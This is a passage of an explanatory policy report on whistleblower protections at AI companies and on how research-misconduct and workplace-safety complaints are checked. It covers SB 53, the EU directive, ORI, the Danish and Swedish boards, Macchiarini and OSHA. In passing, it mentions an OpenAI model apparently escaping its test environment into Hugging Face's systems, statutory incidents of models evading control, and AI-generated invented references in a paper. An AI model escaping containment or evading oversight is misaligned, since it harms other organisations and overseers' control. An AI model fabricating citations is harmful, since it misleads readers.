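If the authority inspected only after reports, the chance would be 100%.

The employer now loses by carrying out its threat. If it dismisses the employee after every inspection, three out of four dismissals will be of loyal employees. The threat also deters the employee less, because one who stays silent still faces a 20% chance of an inspection. Reporting therefore raises that risk by 40 percentage points rather than 60.

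This protection has two drawbacks. Three-quarters of the authority's inspections go to companies that nobody reported, although some of those visits may find problems too. The authority also leaves 40 of the 100 reports without an inspection, which would be very hard to defend if one of them concerned a real danger. It could inspect after every report and still keep the chance that an inspection followed a report at 25%, but it would then have to inspect a third of the companies without reports, raising the total from 240 inspections to 400.

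A new authority could start smaller. Inspecting 15% of the time after a report and 5% of the time without one takes only 60 inspections, and an inspected employer would still infer a 25% chance that someone had reported, because the ratio between the two rates is the same. Chassang and Padró i Miquel similarly recommend first getting people to report, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing.

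These results are theoretical, and real inspections can reveal more than the model allows for. If inspectors ask for one particular log on the first morning, the company can guess what the complaint said, and perhaps who wrote it, even if they often inspect other companies. To avoid this, inspectors would have to request the same range of records on every visit. The authority also has to conduct enough routine inspections for an employer to believe that a visit might be routine. The Office for Human Research Protections now conducts so few routine evaluations that an institution it contacts has good reason to suspect a complaint or another specific concern.

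### Dangers that break no law

Whether a whistleblower is protected also depends on what they report. Most state whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An employee who reports a serious danger that no law prohibits may therefore have no protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.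 According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

A law that protects only reports of illegality may not protect a warning until it is too late to prevent the harm. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had realised beforehand that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. Before the break-in, the employee could have reported only a test with inadequate containment, whereas afterwards they could have reported unauthorised access to another company's systems.

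Such a law also requires staff to make legal judgements. An engineer may be confident that a monitoring system is failing without knowing whether any statute requires the company to have one. Many laws soften this requirement by protecting people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that they are reporting a violation. This protection does not help an engineer who knows that no statute requires the system.

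The usual alternative is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees. Companies could object that experts often disagree about AI risks, and that an engineer who loses an argument about a product launch might call the launch a danger. Requiring the danger to be specific and the engineer's belief to be reasonable excludes some of these cases. The standard would still protect some people who turn out to be wrong, which seems unavoidable if the aim is to hear about dangers before they cause harm.

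### California

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry. It protects someone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, either to a government agency or to a person with authority over them. It does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models.

A 2026 lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may show how this law applies to safety complaints. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024, alleges that xAI dismissed him for repeatedly raising concerns about the safety and biases of its chatbot, Grok. He says he had planned to present his findings to his team in September 2025, but his supervisor dismissed him first. He also alleges that the supervisor misrepresented a model's measurements to try to avoid an audit required by EU rules. Kim's claims remain untested. Neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX had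 commented when the Financial Express reported the case.

Kim says he warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. The general law protects reports of illegality, so that wording helps his claim. His claim would have been weaker if he had warned only that the model was dangerous, because SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job.

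SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, extends protection to some reports of dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include model theft that leads to injury or property loss, and loss of control over a model that leads to injury or death.

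Critics consider this group too small. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow", and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people eligible. The group's exact size is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a court could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent model theft. It could instead include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, an engineer on a product team who finds a serious danger cannot be sure of protection.

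The criticism is weaker when a company breaks the law, because the general law then protects every employee. SB 53 also created more violations to report. The largest developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it to the Attorney General. For example, a junior engineer who has seen a model's internal test results can report a false statement about them with legal protection.

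A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has to meet a high threshold. The danger must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of a few causes, including help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A cyberattack of any size directed by a human user does not count, and hundreds of deaths do not count if they happen in separate incidents. All of this is difficult to estimate before an incident, and an employee who is unsure whether a danger might kill 40 people or 60 may decide not to report it.

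According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these reports, which addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 letter.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom a report accuses. The updates could reduce the doubt that anyone will act, which was common in Beri and Baker's sample. An employee needs only an honest belief that something is wrong to use the channel, but can sue over retaliation only if that belief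 had reasonable cause. Someone who was honest but had weak evidence would therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovered who they were and retaliated.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason for its actions. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and gave another reason. She disputes that reason, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

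SB 53 makes such a case easier for a covered employee to win. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other staff from reporting.

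Lawyers disagree about whether an employee can recover damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that covered employees may seek them, whereas Tech Policy Press criticises a lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The whistleblower section mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but not damages, though it preserves remedies under other laws. The uncertainty probably matters most to someone who reported a danger that broke no law, because the general law might not cover that report. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

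### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and lost pay.

In 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could then use against a company, including a state law on data security, the federal law against hacking and her general power to bring civil cases. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report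 incidents promptly.

These powers mostly concern violations, so a worker could be fully protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, yet the Attorney General could do little about it. California has the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI found that the state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

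The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers a wider group of people than either state's law. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Protecting relatives matters in AI because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, both members of a couple in the San Francisco area often work in the industry. An employer could pressure a whistleblower through a spouse, whom SB 53 would not protect.

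Staff can report inside the company or go directly to an authority, and the AI Office has its own online reporting tool. The directive normally requires an authority to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It also protects some people who go to the press, mainly those whose earlier reports led to no appropriate action and those who reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. National courts provide the remedies, and an employer has to prove it had other grounds for punishing someone who reported.

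The directive covers breaches of EU law rather than dangers in general, a limit similar to that of California's older law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. A developer that ignores a grave danger may be breaching that duty, and an employee can then report the danger as a breach. A broad safety duty can therefore partly substitute for a danger standard, although the employee still has to judge what the duty requires.

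### The federal bill

Staff elsewhere in the United States depend on a patchwork of state laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers the same protection across the country. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

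The bill would set a lower threshold than SB 53 by requiring a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security rather than a possible catastrophe. It would also protect workers whose jobs don't involve safety. Staff could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and would have six years to bring a claim.

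The bill would also stop companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to private arbitration, which can keep disputes out of public view. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites the industry's alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the legislation. The bill offers no rewards, so a worker with valuable shares would be protected against punishment but receive no payment for taking the risk.

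Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the current proposals, though they say it leaves significant gaps. Its passage is uncertain. Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the beginning of December.

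If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill. They will have at least one ally in the House, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and won his seat in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his proposals.

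## How independent experts check a complaint

A sincere complaint can still be wrong. An employee who sees a colleague discard data, for example, may not know that the instrument had failed. Somebody therefore has to check the facts before an authority punishes anyone. In research misconduct cases in the United States, the accused scientist's own institution does most of the checking, and a federal office reviews the result. Denmark and Sweden give the decision to national boards outside the universities.

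### The American system

The US rules are Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to every institution that seeks or receives money for biomedical or behavioural research from the Public Health Service, a group of agencies within HHS that includes the NIH. The revised version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), covers allegations received by institutions on or after 1 January 2026. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which is separate from the office that protects research subjects, supervises the institutions.

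An allegation can pass through four stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An official of the institution | The allegation describes fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, involves Public Health Service support, and is credible and specific enough to point to possible evidence | "Promptly", with no set number of days |
| Inquiry | An official or a committee of experts | There is a reasonable basis for treating the allegation as research misconduct, and early evidence suggests that it may have substance | 90 days, or longer with documented reasons |
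| Investigation | A committee recommends and a senior official decides | The accused more likely than not committed misconduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from accepted practice | 180 days, unless ORI grants an extension |
| Federal review | ORI | The institution acted fairly and competently enough to support its conclusion; ORI may then make its own finding | None |

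The assessment is a screening step in which the official looks only at readily accessible information. The official must open an inquiry if the allegation meets all the criteria. An official who dismisses an allegation must keep notes detailed enough for ORI to review the reasons later. Honest errors, differences of opinion and authorship disputes do not count as misconduct. Conduct from more than six years before the complaint is usually excluded too, but this limit does not apply if the researcher has since reused or cited the disputed results for their own benefit.

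At the inquiry stage, the institution must secure the notebooks and data. Whenever possible, it must do this before or when it tells the accused about the allegation, because a warned researcher could alter the records. The inquiry decides only whether to investigate, so it cannot end in a finding of misconduct. HHS proposed a 60-day limit for inquiries and extended it to 90 days after institutions asked for more time.

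An investigation must begin within 30 days of the decision to hold one. The investigators must interview the accused, the complainant and any available witness with relevant information, and record and transcribe every interview. They must also follow up signs of further misconduct. If every stage takes the full time allowed, without extensions, the inquiry and investigation together last about 300 days.

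The investigation committee recommends a finding, but a senior official of the institution makes the decision. This official cannot be the officer running the procedure but can be a colleague of both that officer and the accused. The institution must send ORI the committee's report along with the decision, so an official who rejected the committee's advice could not hide the disagreement from the government.

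ORI can send the case back with instructions, collect more evidence or carry out its own analysis. HHS can also investigate at any time, and ORI can have HHS take over the cases of an institution that breaks the rules. After a finding, HHS can require a correction or retraction, impose supervision on a researcher's grants, or try to recover the money. A separate procedure can exclude the researcher from federal funding.

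These powers are extensive, but ORI now seldom makes findings of its own. In 2025 it received 446 allegations, opened 147 cases and closed 177, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Fifty of the closures generally concerned allegations that an institution had stopped at the assessment or inquiry stage with ORI's agreement. The other 127 followed a full investigation:

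- In 82 cases, the institution found misconduct but ORI decided that a separate federal finding was unnecessary.
- In 43 cases, the institution found no misconduct and ORI agreed.
- In two cases, ORI made its own finding of misconduct.

Institutions therefore ruled against their own researchers in at least 65% of the cases that reached this point, which is good evidence that self-investigation does not always protect the accused. But the figure excludes allegations that institutions dismissed early, when protecting a valuable scientist would be easiest, and it does not measure how many of the 43 clearances were correct.

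Two findings is low even for ORI, which usually makes about ten a year. A shortage of cases does not seem to explain the decline. Holland & Knight's *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report* gives 713 allegations and 117 new cases for 2024, so allegations fell 37% in 2025 while new cases rose 26%. Staffing may be part of the explanation. According to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*, the office listed about two dozen people on its staff page in March 2025 and has since removed the page. Thousands of federal workers lost their jobs in across-the-board cuts early in the Trump administration, although some later got them back. HHS told the magazine that the office was continuing its oversight.

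When ORI declines to make a finding, the institution's own finding still stands, but the public may never learn of it. ORI can publish its own findings with the researcher's name. HHS proposed letting ORI publish notices of institutional cases that ended without a federal finding, but dropped the idea after many institutions called it overreach and a breach of confidentiality. A university that hires one of the researchers in the 82 cases may not learn what the previous employer concluded.

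The procedure is also expensive. HHS estimated that 230 institutions a year would each spend about 960 hours complying with the revised rules, including 300 hours recording and transcribing interviews, at a cost of roughly $106,000. A university can afford this for a few serious allegations, but not for every comment on PubPeer.

### National boards in Denmark and Sweden

Denmark's national board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, works under a 2017 law. By law its chair must be a High Court judge, and its eight other members are professors from different fields. They normally serve four-year terms. Anyone can complain, usually through the institution where the research took place, and the board can also open a case on its own initiative.

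The board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, decides whether a researcher committed fabrication, falsification or plagiarism intentionally or through gross negligence. It explained in a December 2025 decision that it can consider only scientific products, which include applications for research money. In another case, it refused to consider a statement that a researcher had written for a lawsuit. It does not discipline anyone, because employment decisions remain with the institution.

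The board handles few cases. In 2025 it received seven, decided eleven and found misconduct in two, according to Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026). It sent five cases back to institutions as possible "questionable research practice", a less serious category that universities judge themselves. The board publishes its decisions in full without naming the people involved, so outsiders can at least examine its reasoning.

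In some of these decisions, people who understood the research had to judge whether what happened mattered to it, as well as establish what happened. A computer program could have counted the passages of copied text in two doctoral theses, but the board's findings depended on where those passages were. It found misconduct in the thesis with nine because some of them were in the analysis. It found no misconduct in the thesis with 38 because most were in a background chapter and none were in the author's own analysis.

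In two cases about invented references, the outcome depended on how responsible the researchers were. In one, a researcher submitted an article with ten AI-generated passages citing nonexistent publications, and blamed stress. The board found misconduct. In the other, a grant application by 20 partners contained eight invented references in a part written by an outside consultancy. The accused researchers had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their internal guidelines required, and the board decided that failing to notice the invented references was not gross negligence.

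Splitting cases between the board and the universities can slow them down, because two bodies may have to consider the same complaint. In one case, a complainant accused a scientist of using data from manuscripts the scientist had reviewed for a journal. The board commissioned an outside expert and found no misconduct, partly because the analysis was not new. It then passed the possible conflict of interest to a practice committee, which handles questionable research practice. Praksisudvalget's *Årsberetning 2025* records that the committee saw nothing improper, since reviewers normally work in the same field as the authors.

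A university may also handle a complaint before the national board does. Aalborg University's *AAU Practice Committee Report 2025* describes a case that the university numbered in 2024 and the board decided in October 2025. The board found no plagiarism but returned the case to the university to consider questionable practice. Danish employers can no longer decide serious misconduct cases, but they still have some influence over how quickly a complaint moves and what happens after the decision.

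Sweden's board, known as Npof, has been a government agency since January 2020. ENRIO's *Country Report Sweden* describes its only task as investigating and assessing whether research misconduct has occurred. Its chair has experience as a judge and sits with researchers from several fields. Universities must refer suspected misconduct to the board, and individuals can report it directly. As in Denmark, the board does not impose employment penalties.

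The Swedish board received 32 cases in 2024, 13 from research organisations and 19 from individuals, according to Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025). Letting individuals bring cases directly to the board seems important, since they brought most of them.

The Danish board found misconduct in 18% of the cases it decided in 2025. ORI had two findings and 446 allegations, a ratio of less than 1%, but it counts allegations before anyone has screened them and leaves most findings to institutions. These percentages don't show which country checks complaints more accurately. Measuring accuracy would require re-examining a sample of cases, including those in which the accused was cleared.

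### The Macchiarini case

Sweden used to leave misconduct cases to the universities, as the United States does. It changed its system after the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, rejected the conclusions of the expert it had appointed.

Paolo Macchiarini was a surgeon at the institute and at Karolinska University Hospital. In 2011 he implanted a plastic windpipe, coated with the patient's own stem cells, in a man with a tumour. He gave similar implants to two more patients in Stockholm and published papers describing promising results. All three patients eventually died.

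In 2014 four doctors at the hospital, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, complained to the institute. They had compared the papers with the patients' medical records and concluded that Macchiarini had made the results look much better than they were. Pierre Delaere, a Belgian surgeon who had long doubted the method, also complained.

The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, to investigate. He had the relevant expertise, came from outside the institute, and could compare the published claims with hospital records. In May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct in seven papers.

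Macchiarini disputed the report, and he and his co-authors sent the institute more material. In August 2015 its vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, ruled that some of the work fell below the institute's standards but that Macchiarini had not committed misconduct. Macchiarini kept his post.

The institute changed its position only after Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the operations in January 2016. Hamsten resigned the next month, admitting that he had misjudged Macchiarini, and the institute dismissed the surgeon in March. A national expert group found misconduct in six papers in October 2017. The institute ruled in June 2018 that Macchiarini and six other researchers were responsible for misconduct, three years after Gerdin delivered his report. In 2023 a Swedish appeals court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients.

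Hospital managers accused the four doctors who made the complaint of breaching patients' privacy by looking at the records that supported it, and the doctors said the managers threatened to dismiss them. When the institute finally found misconduct in 2018, it included one of the four among the seven researchers responsible because he had co-authored an early paper. One can argue for holding every author responsible, but a co-author who notices fraud may now decide it is safer to say nothing.

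Gerdin examined the right evidence and reached a conclusion that two later inquiries largely confirmed. His conclusion had no effect because the institute could overrule him, and the institute had recruited Macchiarini, promoted his work and stood to be embarrassed by a finding against him. Even an independent expert's report is only advice if the accused institution makes the decision.

A single expert can be wrong, and a university should consider new material from the accused, as Hamsten's defenders could argue. But neither point requires the university to judge that material itself. It could have sent Macchiarini's reply back to Gerdin or to another outside expert. A rule could also require an institution that disagrees with an expert to refer the case to an outside body, which is close to what Sweden now requires for every serious allegation.

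The American rules would not have prevented Hamsten's decision. A senior official at a US university can also reject a committee's recommendation, but ORI would then receive the full file and could make its own finding. This safeguard depends on ORI having enough staff to read the file closely and enough confidence to disagree with a famous university.

Finland's system also leaves the decision with the institution. Its national board on research integrity, TENK, gives opinions on cases that universities have investigated. In an opinion published in August, TENK (2026) reviewed a case involving extensive breaches of good scientific practice in published work. It found that the investigators' final report and the rector's decision were both deficient, and returned the case to the same university to reconsider.

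A single scandal cannot show how often institutions overrule sound findings. Judging by the American figures, universities often rule against their own staff. An institution is probably most likely to overrule a sound finding when the accused brings in a lot of money or prestige, or runs the institution, as in the Dana-Farber case.

### Why one check may not be enough

Even an accurate expert makes mistakes. If few of the submitted complaints are sound, most of the complaints the expert upholds can be wrong. Statisticians call the share of submitted complaints that are sound the base rate.

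Imagine that an authority receives 200 complaints, of which 20 are sound. Its experts correctly uphold 90% of the sound complaints and wrongly uphold 10% of the others. They therefore uphold 18 sound complaints and 18 unsound ones:

20 × 0.9 = 18

180 × 0.1 = 18

The experts are right 90% of the time, but half of the people they find against are innocent. There are nine unsound complaints for every sound one, so even a small error rate produces many false findings.

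Now suppose that a different group of experts checks the 36 upheld complaints. If this group has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the original experts, the results improve considerably. The fractions are averages over many such batches:

| | Sound complaints | Unsound complaints | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Upheld after one check | 18 | 18 | 50% |
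| Upheld after two independent checks | 16.2 | 1.8 | 90% |

A second check reduces false findings from 18 to 1.8. It adds relatively little work, because the new experts examine 36 cases rather than 200. But the system now misses 3.8 of the 20 sound complaints, compared with two after a single check. This may be a good trade in a misconduct case that could end someone's career. It would be a worse one if the missed complaints concerned a danger to patients, so an authority might act provisionally on a single check when people are at risk.

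Rechecking dismissed complaints can introduce more errors than it corrects. The original experts dismissed 164 complaints, of which only two were sound. If another group with the same error rates examined all 164, it would on average recover 1.8 sound complaints but wrongly uphold 16.2 others. An authority therefore has a reason to limit reopening to complaints with new evidence or a clear fault in the procedure, though under such a rule the Macchiarini complainants would have needed to find one or the other.

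Screening before the main check is often more useful. If staff could remove 100 of the 180 unsound complaints without losing any sound ones, the experts would uphold 18 sound complaints and only eight unsound ones. The share of upheld complaints that were sound would rise from 50% to 69%, even if the experts were no more accurate. The assessment stage in the American rules can have this effect, provided that the official in charge does not also discard complaints because they are inconvenient.

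All these numbers are invented. Nobody knows what share of research complaints are sound, and it probably varies a great deal with the kind of complaint. A complaint that shows the same western blot under two labels is much more likely to be sound than an anonymous letter that accuses a rival of fraud without naming a paper.

The calculation also assumes that the two groups make mistakes independently, which they rarely do. Both groups usually work from the same records, so if the institution failed to secure a laboratory notebook, neither will see it. They may belong to the same small field and share its assumptions about what normal data looks like. The later group also knows what the earlier one concluded, and disagreeing takes more work and courage than agreeing.

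The American rules allow several of these connections. An institution can appoint the same committee members to the inquiry and the investigation, and ORI begins its review with the institution's file. If the new reviewers repeated the earlier conclusion in half of the 36 upheld cases and checked the other half independently, they would uphold 17.1 sound complaints and 9.9 unsound ones. About 37% of the findings would be wrong, compared with 10% if every check had been independent. Adding reviewers helps much less than it appears to if they all rely on the same people and papers.

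### What makes an expert independent

An expert's independence depends partly on who appoints them. Gerdin had no reason to protect Macchiarini, but the institute chose Gerdin, set his task and decided what to do with his report. Members of the Danish board are more independent because they hold fixed terms and the institution under examination does not select them. A middle option is to let the accused and the complainant object to a proposed expert. HHS included this option in its draft rules, then removed it because it was meant only as an example.

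Pay can create a similar problem. An expert who hopes for more work from a university has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Payment by a public authority or from a common fund would weaken that incentive. Under the American rules, people who handle a case may not have an unresolved personal, professional or financial conflict of interest with the complainant, the accused or a witness. The list does not mention the institution, so a professor who is paid by the university and depends on its reputation can investigate a colleague in another department.

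HHS allows an institution that is too small to investigate without a conflict of interest to report all its allegations to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which works with it on a suitable process. Small institutions hold 61.8% of the research integrity assurances on file with ORI, so this situation is common, although they probably account for a much smaller share of the research.

Past ties are harder to judge because the people who know most about a technique have often worked with each other. They may have written papers together, trained in the same laboratory or competed for the same grants, and rivalry can bias an expert as much as friendship can. TENK decided in a recent opinion that an expert could give evidence despite working in the same unit as the accused. That may be sensible when an expert only explains a method, but it would be a poor rule for choosing who decides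 the case. One practical solution is for a close specialist to explain the technical questions and people from neighbouring fields to draw the conclusion. Everyone involved should disclose their connections before seeing the evidence, which conflict-of-interest rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI also aim to ensure.

An independent expert needs the raw evidence, because someone who sees only the published figures usually cannot tell whether the original experiment took place. If the institution selects the files, it can also influence the expert's conclusion without speaking to the expert. METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that have examined AI companies, would have the same problem if a company chose which logs they could read.

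Good access to records does not help if the records are poor. In a Danish case from 2025, a complainant alleged that a researcher had invented data, because the files lacked results from the nine animals that each experimental group was supposed to include. The board thought the researcher might have measured the same animal several times and mistakenly counted each measurement as a separate animal. It could not tell whether the unreliable measurements came from incompetence or deception, and it did not find misconduct.

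Under the American rules, a researcher's failure to produce records counts as evidence of misconduct if they claim to have the records but refuse to hand them over. Destroying records also counts if the institution can show that the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. A broader rule that treated every missing record as proof of guilt would punish disorganised but honest researchers.

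### What the accused is owed

Some complaints are wrong, so a fair procedure has to give the accused a realistic chance to show it. The American rules require the institution to notify the accused in writing by the time an inquiry begins, and to tell them about any allegations it adds later. A vague notice would be of little use, because a researcher can hardly respond to a claim that their work is unreliable without specifics, such as which two panels in a figure are said to come from the same sample.

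The accused can comment on the inquiry report and on the draft investigation report. They have 30 days to comment on the draft, and the institution must give them the evidence the committee relied on, or supervised access to it. The institution or HHS has to prove misconduct, and must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error. In the Macchiarini case, the harm came from letting the institution decide, without another outside check, that the reply was convincing, rather than from the right to reply itself.

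Confidentiality protects people whom an investigation may clear. Until the institution makes a final finding of misconduct, it may share the names of the accused, the complainant and the witnesses only with those who need to know. These can include co-authors and journals, since a journal may need to warn readers about unreliable data. If the accused is cleared, the institution must make reasonable efforts to restore their reputation if they ask. Restoring it may be impossible if the accusation began as a public post, and the confidentiality rules do not bind outsiders who publish their own evidence.

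The complainant's confidentiality is weaker than it seems. Investigators must interview the complainant, and the accused cannot attend witness interviews but must receive the transcripts. The transcripts let the accused answer the evidence, but they can also reveal to a senior scientist which junior colleague complained. The rules require institutions to take reasonable steps against retaliation, and ORI handles complaints about it.

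A researcher has 30 days to appeal an ORI finding to an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within HHS. The judge decides whether the finding is reasonable and free of serious error, using only the existing record. Neither side can demand new documents from the other. The judge then recommends a ruling to another HHS official, the Assistant Secretary for Health, who can change or reject it. The researcher can go to court only after finishing this process. In Sweden, a researcher whom the national board finds responsible can appeal to an administrative court, which is independent of both the board and the university.

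Complainants have fewer rights than the researchers they accuse. An American institution does not have to tell them whether its inquiry will lead to an investigation or show them the draft report. The rules also give them no right to appeal if it dismisses their complaint. They can write to the Office of Research Integrity, which can respond to an allegation at any time, but they cannot make it act. A complainant who hears nothing may reasonably assume that nobody looked at the evidence and take it to a journalist.

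## When a complaint sends inspectors into a laboratory

A university can dismiss a scientist's complaint that a colleague invented data, and the scientist has no right of appeal. But if the scientist signs a complaint that a broken fume hood is exposing staff to toxic vapour, the law may require the US government to send an inspector. Regulators of workplaces, medical experiments, animal research and chemical weapons differ widely in how much power they give complainants and in what their inspectors can do on arrival.

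### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, treats a laboratory much like any other workplace. Its federal inspectors cover companies and private universities but not state employees, so a researcher at a public university depends on the state having its own safety programme.

The duty to inspect comes from section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, reproduced in OSHA's *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*. Employees or their representative can request an inspection if they believe that a violation of a safety standard threatens physical harm, or that there is an imminent danger. They must sign a written request that explains their grounds "with reasonable particularity". If the agency finds reasonable grounds to believe them, it "shall make a special inspection" as soon as practicable.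 It cannot then refuse because of its workload or the employer's reputation. If it finds no reasonable grounds, it must tell the employees in writing.

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* calls such a request a formal complaint. Only a current employee or an employee's representative can make one, so a technician who resigned last month cannot. The representative can be a union, a lawyer, a relative, a member of the clergy or a campaign group, but normally the employee should have requested or approved the complaint. A group that has only read about a dangerous laboratory does not qualify. An employee who complains through OSHA's website can sign by giving a name and ticking a box.

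OSHA staff ask the complainant what the hazard is, where it is, how often people are exposed to it, whether the employer knows, and whether there have been injuries or near misses. Someone who works beside the hazard can usually answer these questions, and the complainant does not have to prove anything. The area director can decline to inspect if there is substantial reason to believe that the employer has fixed the problem or is fixing it. An employee whose formal complaint does not lead to an inspection can ask for a review.

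Outsiders and former employees can also prompt an inspection, though they cannot require one. Under the manual, OSHA normally inspects if any complaint with reasonable grounds alleges a serious hazard, or if the employer has a recent record of grave violations. For most other complaints, it opens an inquiry, describing the alleged hazard to the employer by telephone, email or letter. The employer has about five working days to investigate, correct any problem and reply, preferably with photographs or measurements. OSHA also asks the employer to post the letter where staff can read it.

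OSHA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) both ask accused institutions to investigate themselves, but OSHA also tells the complainant what the employer replied, and the complainant can dispute it. If the employer claims to have repaired the fume hood, the person who uses it every day can say whether that is true. A current employee can make a formal complaint by putting the objection in writing and signing it, and a false or inadequate reply from the employer is itself a ground for an inspection. This kind of check takes little effort, but it works only if the complainant still has access to the hazard and is willing to continue.

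OSHA has long defended inquiries as a way to save inspectors for the worst hazards. *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies*, a 2004 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that many OSHA officials had trouble with complainants who gave wrong information about a hazard. Such errors could lead the agency to misjudge how serious the hazard was.

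OSHA inspectors can enter at reasonable times without delay, examine equipment and materials, and question staff in private. They can demand documents and testimony under oath. A representative of the employer and one authorised by the employees may accompany them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an employer can refuse entry until OSHA obtains a warrant. The scope of the visit must match the complaint. An inspector who comes about a fume hood needs probable cause to inspect the rest of the building, though a hazard in plain view can provide it.

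These limits protect employers from open-ended searches, but they make it harder to hide why the inspector came. The Act requires OSHA to give the employer a copy of the formal complaint by the time of the inspection. OSHA removes the complainant's name on request, and the manual forbids staff to provide any information that would identify the person, but a description of the fault may still reveal who complained. An employee who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to report it to OSHA.

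After an inspection, OSHA can issue citations, impose fines and set deadlines for repairs. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. OSHA needs a court order to close a dangerous operation against the employer's wishes.

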